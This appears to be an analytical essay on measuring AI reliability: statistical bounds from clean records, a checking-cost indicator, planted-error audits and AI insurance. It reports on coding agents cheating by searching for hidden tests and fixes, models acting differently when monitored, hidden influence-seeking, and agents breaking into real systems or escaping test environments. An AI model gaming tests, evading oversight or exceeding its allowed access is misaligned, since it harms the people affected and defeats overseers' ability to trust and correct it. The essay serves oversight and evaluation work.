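Most of the mistakes reviewers correct are probably errors of skill, such as a misread table or a bug. Suppose a firm's reviewers make 100 corrections a month, 90 for errors of skill and 10 for shortcuts. A new model halves the errors of skill and doubles the shortcuts. The reviewers now make 65 corrections a month, so rework has fallen by 35 percent even though the new model is less aligned than the old one.

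Skill also affects how often a system cheats. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models unseen problems in an environment where they couldn't obtain the answers. Nearly every model tried to anyway. Some searched the project's history for the official fix, then the files where version control stores old code, then the whole computer for a newer copy of the program or the hidden tests. They did this mostly on the hardest problems. Gui thinks they learned the habit in training environments where the answer was available.

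If models cheat mainly when they are stuck, a more skilled model will cheat less even if it is just as inclined to cheat. Suppose an agent cheats on 40 percent of the tasks it can't solve honestly. If it can't solve 25 percent of its tasks, it cheats on 10 percent of all its tasks. If its successor also cheats on 40 percent of the tasks it can't solve, but those make up only 2.5 percent of the total, it cheats on 1 percent. The successor looks ten times better behaved only because it gets stuck less often, so it is fairer to compare how often the two models cheat on tasks that neither can solve.

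Cheating is also difficult to count. Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable at spotting it, and so plants loopholes in the tasks and uses a program to detect when an agent exploits them. Without such a check, a model that cheats more subtly will appear to cheat less.

Users' complaints have the same weakness. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. About 43 percent concern overeagerness and only 6 percent reward hacking. Nobody has verified the reports or knows how many sessions passed without incident. Users are also annoyed at once when an agent does too much, but they may be pleased that a test passed without realizing the agent gamed it.

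### What a clean record proves

Now suppose reviewers look for misbehaviour and find none. If a system fails at rate p and each case is independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. By the same rule, Lijo's firm needed 352 clean drafts to be sure its error rate was below 0.85 percent.

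| Clean cases | Upper bound on the failure rate | Cost at $15 per check |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | $4,500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $45,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | $45 million |

A bound of 1 percent is good enough for many kinds of drafting but far too loose for an agent that could empty a bank account. Few firms could collect the record needed to establish a tight enough bound for such an agent.

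The bound also holds only if the checkers notice every failure. If they notice only a fraction d, it rises to 3/(d × n). The programmers who reviewed an agent's Python code caught about 40 percent of its silent errors. At that rate, 300 clean cases bound the failure rate at 2.5 percent instead of 1 percent. The cases must also be independent, because 300 reports written from one template may all avoid a fault that another template would trigger.

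Most importantly, the bound covers only work like the sampled work. Zhang's 0.0 percent for monitor evasion comes from 3,671 of Transluce's own sessions, so at most one of them was a severe case. If none were, the bound is about 0.08 percent. The rate in the public dataset was more than 20 times that bound. The users, tasks and models may all have differed, and no one could have inferred the higher rate from Transluce's results alone.

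Anthropic has had a similar experience on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, of which 9.2 million needed closer review, and found no others as serious.

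Four in 481 million is less than one in 100 million. But all four incidents happened in tests built by one outside partner, whose misconfigured system was connected to the internet although the model's instructions described a simulation. Misbehaviour was more common when the model had more opportunity for it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond what the test allowed and affected real people and organisations. Developers normally run such tests with some safeguards off, so this 21 percent rate isn't an estimate for ordinary use. But it shows that an average over millions of harmless tasks can reveal very little about the few dangerous ones.

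Even after an incident, people can disagree about whether alignment was the problem. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms that includes a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the best explanation was the misconfiguration, not misaligned goals. The company later backed away from the letter. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames poor operational security and two alignment problems, namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

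### Systems that can tell when someone is checking

If a system behaves differently when nobody is checking, no number of clean checked cases can show how reliable it is the rest of the time. Suppose a firm reads every report its AI writes for large clients and none of those for small ones. After 3,000 clean reports, the firm can put the failure rate for large clients below 0.1 percent. But if the AI can recognise a large client from the name, that result doesn't limit how often the reports for small clients fail.

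The firm can fix this by choosing reports at random after the AI has written them. The AI then can't know which ones somebody will read, and the bound applies to all of them. Random checks help less with rare opportunities to misbehave. If one task in 100,000 gives an agent access to something worth stealing, a random sample of 300 tasks has only a 0.3 percent chance of including such a task.

A system can come to behave this way without anyone intending it. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, argues that machine learning makes it easier to pursue goals that people can measure, such as persuading someone, than goals they can't, such as helping that person find out what is true. A firm can measure whether reviewers accept the work, but it cares about whether the work is right. These goals coincide only to the extent that reviewers can tell right work from wrong.

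Christiano's more serious worry is about systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such a system would do well in training because that is how it gains influence. If people then give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, an influence-seeking system does best by seeming nice. Christiano also points out that people who fix every small failure may never see a medium-sized one that would warn them. A firm that retrains its AI on the errors its reviewers catch runs a version of this risk, since the training removes only the misbehaviour that reviewers can see.

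Christiano says he doesn't know how common such systems would be. One reason he gives for optimism is that developers build a system by gradually modifying earlier ones, so it may already be doing roughly what they want before it is clever enough to benefit from deception.

In a made-up example, a firm initially thinks there is an 80 percent chance that its AI is aligned, a 15 percent chance that it has misalignment that would visibly spoil 2 percent of tasks, and a 5 percent chance that it has misalignment that it hides whenever somebody checks. The firm then checks 300 tasks and finds no lapses. A visibly misaligned system would have only about a 1 in 430 chance of producing that record, so the record nearly rules it out. A system that hides its misalignment would always produce a clean record. The total chance of misalignment therefore falls from 20 percent to about 6 percent, and another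 million clean tasks won't lower it much further. People who disagree about how much reliable output should reassure them often disagree about the initial chance of hidden misalignment.

The firm needs a different kind of evidence to bring the 5 percent down. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to justify trust in an output, by examining the output itself or by examining the process that produced it. Anyone can check the prime factors of a number by multiplying them, regardless of who or what supplied them. Most trust relies on both the output and the process. A patient trusts a prescription partly because the dose looks normal and partly because a trained doctor wrote it.

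Carlsmith suspects that people, with help from AI they have reason to trust, could check much of what they want from very capable systems, such as a cancer drug or a solar cell, by looking at the output. They would still need to know something about how it was produced, to rule out faked data or tampering with the instruments. As systems become faster and better at deception, more of the justification for trusting the output has to come from the process or from an independent checker.

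A firm that stops reading its AI's drafts is trusting the process that produces them. Its past checks justify that trust only if the process stays the same, including after the checks stop. Evidence about the process could come from how the developer trained the model, from studies of its internal workings, or from tests that the model can't distinguish from real work. Some of this evidence is getting harder to collect. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

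### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) tries to make this kind of case for the company's own models. It separates pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour generally, from context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in certain situations. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. It bases this judgment on experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training experiments and its alignment tests.

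Ordinary reliable work supports the same conclusion, since pervasive misalignment should show up somewhere in a large body of work. It is much weaker evidence against misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. The report lists as limitations that such misalignment may be more harmful and harder to find than Anthropic expects, and that Anthropic's models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

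METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but redacted nothing.

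METR's explanation gives a reason to doubt that reliability is a sign of safety. More capable models make fewer mistakes, so firms check them less. If limited capability is what keeps the risk low, greater capability also removes the main protection. Firms could then spend less on checks while the danger rises, even if every firm has measured its error rate correctly.

### The case that alignment is going well

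Researchers who are optimistic about alignment have reasons besides clean output, and Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes several of them. In 2019, leading researchers were still debating whether AI would ever understand human values. The systems of the time learned by trial and error in simulations, as when AlphaGo Zero played millions of games of Go against itself. Language models instead start by learning from vast amounts of human writing. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his job in AI safety because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work, thinks this gives them a fairly natural understanding of what people value.

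He also thinks developers can find a problem in one model and correct it in the next, because he doesn't expect any single model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. New models have been only somewhat better than the ones before, and they are expensive to train. Developers can also test remedies on models they have deliberately made misaligned. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who is much less optimistic overall, says that basic methods for using AI to oversee more capable AI have worked better than he expected.

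Gradual progress also makes reliable output stronger evidence of alignment. A system that hides its aims perfectly would probably have had predecessors that hid them badly, and somebody should have caught those. Researchers have caught many models cheating, often clumsily, and the best recent models cheat in about 1 percent of Gray Swan's runs. On this view, the 5 percent in the example is too high. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even if alignment research makes no further progress.

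Many researchers who disagree accept much of this about current models. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document written for Anthropic's staff, calls most of today's language models "pretty well aligned". Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that the field is still working "on easy mode" because models aren't yet really superhuman. Greenblatt expects many methods to break down once models are superhuman. The clumsy earlier models are less reassuring if developers fixed only the misbehaviour they could see, as Christiano feared.

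The incidents of 2026 fit either account. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. An optimist can say that people noticed the breach and learned from it. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) thinks that Anthropic has avoided anything as severe partly through luck, and that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety.

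The dispute matters less to a firm deciding how closely to check this year's invoices than to the developers of the next model. Both sides would accept a long, randomly sampled record as good evidence about how the firm's current model handles routine work. They would disagree about whether to extend that confidence to a much more capable successor. Greenblatt believes that the risk depends heavily on how hard people work to reduce it. If so, developers who did less safety work because the records were clean would weaken one of the causes of those records.

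## Building an indicator from checking costs

A firm can always spend less on checks by letting more errors through, so its spending alone is a poor indicator of the AI's trustworthiness. A better indicator is what the firm would have to spend on checks to hold the escape rate at a fixed level, such as 1 percent. This amount falls when the AI makes fewer errors, but not when the firm simply checks less.

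### How to calculate it

Suppose the AI makes an error in a share p of its drafts, people check a share q of the drafts, and a check catches a share d of the errors. If the firm repairs every error it catches, the escape rate is

e = p × (1 − qd)

To hold the escape rate at a target e*, the firm has to check a share (1 − e*/p) / d of the drafts. If a check costs c, the indicator, in dollars per draft, is

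I = c × (1 − e*/p) / d

If the AI errs less often than the target allows, the indicator is zero. If the share to check is above 1, checking every draft isn't enough, and the firm needs a better way of checking. The formula assumes the firm picks drafts to check at random. A firm that can tell which drafts are doubtful needs fewer checks.

The indicator also falls when checks become cheaper or catch more errors, even if the AI hasn't changed. To isolate the AI's effect, the firm should calculate the indicator for both years using the same c and d.

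Collecting the numbers takes six steps:

1. Choose a basket of tasks, and write down what counts as an error in each and how much harm it would do.
2. Record how many drafts people check and what the checks cost.
3. Draw a random sample of accepted drafts, including ones nobody checked, and have experts review them without seeing the first reviewer's decision. This gives the escape rate.
4. Plant known errors in some drafts before review and count how many the checkers catch. Remove the ones they miss before anyone uses the work.
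5. Ask customers and others who rely on the work what the remaining errors cost them.
6. Find out what it cost to hold the same escape rate when people did the work without AI, and subtract it.

### Two firms that halve their spending

Two firms each use AI to write 10,000 drafts a year, and the AI errs in 7 percent of them. People check every draft, at $15 each, and catch six of every seven errors, so 1 percent of accepted drafts contain an error. A year later, both firms check only half of their drafts. Firm A has a new model that errs in 1.75 percent of drafts, while firm B still has the old model but a smaller budget.

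| | Both firms before | Firm A after | Firm B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on checks | $150,000 | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| Errors found and repaired | 600 | 75 | 300 |
| Errors in accepted drafts | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Escape rate | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Cost of holding the escape rate at 1% | $150,000 | $75,000 | $150,000 |

Spending on checks is the same at both firms. Firm B's repairs have halved too, but only because it checks half as many drafts and so finds half as many errors. The indicator halves at firm A and stays the same at firm B. If people working without AI needed $6 of checking per draft to reach 1 percent, the cost that AI adds falls from $9 to $1.50 at firm A.

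Firm B may still gain financially if its customers bear most of the losses. If a missed error costs $400 and a repair $60, as in the earlier example, its 300 extra missed errors cost $120,000, which is more than the $93,000 it saves on checks and repairs. But if customers bear $300 of each loss, the errors cost the firm only $30,000, and it comes out $63,000 ahead.

Firm B would have to review about 425 accepted drafts from each year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise from 1 to 4 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. If a careful second review costs $45, each year's sample costs about $19,000. A sample of 100 is too small. At an escape rate of 1 percent, it contains two or more errors about a quarter of the time, and at 4 percent it contains two or fewer almost as often.

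Detecting a rise from 1 to 2 percent would take about 2,300 drafts from each year, so Firm A can't prove much with 425. If it finds four errors, its true escape rate could be from about 0.3 to 2.4 percent.

Suppose firm B's reviewers had instead opened every draft but spent half as long on each, and caught only three of every seven errors. Every figure in firm B's column down to the escape rate would be the same. Planted errors would reveal the difference, because reviewers would catch 43 percent of those in the drafts they opened instead of 86 percent. About 20 planted errors in each year would usually be enough to show the difference, because every planted error tests the reviewers, whereas most drafts in a random sample contain no error.

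### What other fields have learned from planted errors

At many airports, software projects images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed 1.2 million of these fake threats, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who noticed more of the fakes also did better in covert tests, where people tried to smuggle real items through. But screeners caught only 79 percent of the real items, a smaller share than they caught of the fakes. Planted errors are therefore better for comparing checkers or years than for estimating how many real errors get through.

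In the first half-year, telling better screeners from worse ones with minimal reliability required about 93 fakes per screener. In the last, it required 189. By then, scores had risen until most screeners were close to the maximum. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had simply seen the same images too often, although the airport replaced at least a tenth of the images every year.

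A crime laboratory in Houston hides fake cases among its real ones. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that analysts had completed 901 of these fakes by the end of 2018, all satisfactorily, and had recognised 51 of them. The clues included handwriting that was too neat for a police officer and a gun that one examiner thought "smelled familiar". The laboratory gives a gift card to anyone who spots a fake and explains how, then uses the explanation to make later fakes more convincing.

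The fakes also uncovered a mistake outside the analysis, when a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box requesting fingerprint work. By 2018 the laboratory aimed to plant fakes equal to 5 percent of its completed cases. Hundl and colleagues think such a programme needs at least two full-time staff. An announced test would be easier to run, but *Blind testing in firearms* warns that analysts may behave differently when they know they are being tested, which can inflate their accuracy.

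Researchers have begun to test AI checkers in the same way. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Omissions were also the most common fault in AI-drafted medical notes, so a hospital that planted only wrong facts would overestimate its checkers.

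Litvak didn't count false alarms. A checker that objects to everything would catch every planted error, so *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) also gives its reviewers clean copies of the papers. *To Err Is Human* (2025) instead has people judge whether the errors a checker reports in published papers are real.

### Reviewing accepted work again

Planted errors test only for mistakes that somebody thought to plant, so a firm also needs the second review. At the Houston laboratory, a second examiner sometimes repeats a comparison of bullets or cartridge cases without seeing the first examiner's conclusion. The two examiners disagreed in eight of 40 such reviews and settled all eight by discussion. If reviewers of AI drafts disagreed as often, counting every disagreement as an error would hide an escape rate of 1 percent, so the firm needs a way to decide who is right.

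AI could make second reviews much cheaper, but it often looks for different things than people do. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) studied reviews of the instruction files that guide coding agents. In 109 of the 139 cases where people and AI had both reviewed an AI-written file, people raised a concern that the AI had missed. In a separate test, three AI reviewers reproduced between 1.3 and 3.9 percent of 1,912 concerns that people had raised. The scoring was strict, and a second group of people would probably have missed many of these concerns too. Still, people should review at least part of the sample, especially for work where the likely fault is an omission.

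### Who could collect the data

Many organisations already have some of the numbers. Engineering analytics show which code changes people reviewed, but not how many minutes they spent or how many faults they missed. Hospital trials can record more. The MASAI breast screening trial, for example, counted both the readings and the cancers that turned up later. The EU's platform reports give error rates but not the cost of review. Developers' risk reports describe misbehaviour and safeguards but can't show what customers spend on checks.

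A single firm could apply all six steps to its own work, as long as the people who plant errors and draw the sample don't answer to the people they are testing. In Houston, a separate quality division does this and reports to the laboratory's top management. Comparing firms would require an outside body, because each firm would otherwise choose its own tasks and definition of an error.

### Insurance as a price of trust

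An insurer that covers AI mistakes loses money if it underestimates the risk, so its premiums might reveal how much it trusts the AI. Fortune (2025) describes a startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), that wants to offer better terms to AI systems that pass its audit, much as car insurers do for cars with airbags.

Car insurance already has an example. Bloomberg's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026) reports that the insurer Lemonade charges about 50 percent less per mile when Tesla's Full Self-Driving system is on. Insurance Journal's *Insurtech Lemonade Starts Autonomous Car Product With Tesla’s Data* (2026) reports that Lemonade can do this because Tesla gives it data that distinguish automated from human driving. The discount suggests that Lemonade expects fewer claims, though it may also be meant to attract customers.

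But Lemonade insures the system together with the driver who supervises it. A premium for AI-written reports would likewise depend on how well the firm checked them, so it could be low because the AI was good or because the reviewers were careful. The premium covers the losses that remain after checking, so it needs to be read alongside the cost of the checks.

Most AI liability insurance isn't priced precisely enough to be useful in this way. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* calls the total premium for dedicated policies "immaterial". Many technology firms instead buy an ordinary policy with an AI clause, at a price that depends on revenue, headcount, industry and past claims. So Firm B's premium wouldn't change when its escape rate quadrupled, at least until customers made claims. Joerg Proeve, who wrote the article, hasn't seen anyone publicly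 demonstrate a link between an AI system's test scores and the losses it causes.

Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI altogether. More than 60 filed for exclusions in 2026, and state regulators have approved over 80 percent of such requests (Allen, 2026, *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*). A standard exclusion introduced in January removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). But filing for an exclusion doesn't commit an insurer to using it. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own, and one of the people who wrote the standard forms told Insurance Journal he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026).

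Specialist insurers sell AI cover, with limits of up to $25 million from Armilla AI (2026) and $50 million from AIUC. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that insurers were sorting AI risks by type. Some advertise cover for a model whose performance declines, and others for false output. The comparison relies mostly on insurers' public statements, so it doesn't show which claims they would pay.

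Much AI risk also sits in older policies that neither include nor exclude it. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, by Rosanes, cites a report by AIUC that puts more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents in such policies. AIUC sells insurance that covers AI explicitly, so it has a reason to emphasise the problem. But if the figure is even roughly right, insurers don't price most of this risk separately.

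An insurer can have good reasons to exclude even a reliable AI system, so an exclusion doesn't necessarily show deep distrust. Lyons points out that AI can turn one error into thousands of identical claims. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a one in 1,000 chance per year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, claims come to between $4 million and $16 million in most years. If all the clients use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and $10 billion in the other. The expected loss is $10 million a year in both cases, but few insurers could survive a $10 billion loss.

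Premiums can also leave out losses that the policyholder doesn't bear. Allen reports that OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A customer that pays $50,000 a year and loses $2 million to a faulty answer can recover at most $50,000, so the premium on a policy covering OpenAI's liability under that contract would reflect only a fraction of the harm.

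Premiums may become more informative as claims accumulate. Allen cites two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who consider the worries about insuring AI exaggerated and expect a dedicated market to develop as it did for cyberattacks, which took about 20 years to mature. Even then, cyber insurers often relied on what applicants told them about their security, and Proeve recalls that many applicants who claimed to use a basic login protection hadn't set it up properly.

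### How the indicator can fail

A firm that wins customers or lower premiums with a good score will look for ways to improve it. Cutting checks won't help, because the escape rate will rise, but hiring lenient second reviewers might. If firm B's second reviewers overlook three-quarters of the remaining errors, it will report an escape rate of 1 percent and an indicator of $7.50 per draft, the same as firm A. An auditor could detect this from the 300 errors firm B's own checkers found, because an AI that errs in 1.75 percent of 10,000 drafts makes only 175 errors. Auditors should therefore ask for the repair records as well as the escape rate.

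Checkers can also learn to recognise planted errors, especially if their jobs depend on the results. The EU requires extra training for airport screeners who miss too many fake threats, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. If checkers recognise 20 percent of the planted errors and catch half of the rest, the firm will record a catch rate of 60 percent, even though they catch only 50 percent of real errors. AI checkers could have the same problem, since some models can detect when they are being tested.

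The basket of tasks goes out of date as firms give AI harder work. Suppose a firm's cost of holding the escape rate at 1 percent falls from $15 to $7.50 per report, and the firm then starts using AI for an equal number of contracts, which cost $30 each to check. The average cost rises to $18.75, although the AI has improved at the only task it did in both years. If the firm keeps the old basket, it misses the contracts. It should track the checking cost of each task separately from year to year and add new tasks as it starts using AI for them.

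Rare harms are the hardest to cover, because a random sample will usually miss them. Incident reports can fill part of this gap. In a report published in May, METR documented 44 cases of misaligned behaviour by agents from all the major developers, according to Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*. Allen proposes a national database where firms could report incidents confidentially, modelled on the one American pilots use to report near misses. But calculating a failure rate also requires a count of the tasks that went well.

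### Tests of alignment to run alongside it

A lower indicator shows that the AI is more reliable at the sampled work. Treating it as evidence of alignment requires testing how the AI behaves when it has a reason to misbehave and expects to get away with it.

One such test gives an agent the same tasks with and without signs that somebody is monitoring it. If the agent takes forbidden shortcuts in 1 percent of the runs with those signs and 4 percent of the runs without them, about 425 runs of each kind would usually reveal the difference, by the same arithmetic as for firm B. Another test plants an opportunity to misbehave, such as a password left in a file, and records whether the agent takes it, as Efroni's benchmark does with loopholes. Covert tests at airports are similar, and they cover bag searches and pat-downs, which projected images can't test. Developers should run the planted-opportunity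 test in an environment isolated from real systems.

Comparing an old model with a new one requires some tasks that neither can solve honestly, so that greater skill isn't mistaken for better alignment. Outside reviewers should also examine how the developer trained the model and what the developer's own monitoring found, as METR did in part for Anthropic.

If a model fails any of these tests, a firm should hesitate to reduce its checking even if the indicator has fallen. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because the model may have recognised that it was being tested. The firm should therefore keep reviewing a random sample of real drafts for as long as it uses the AI, and repeat the other tests whenever the supplier changes the model.
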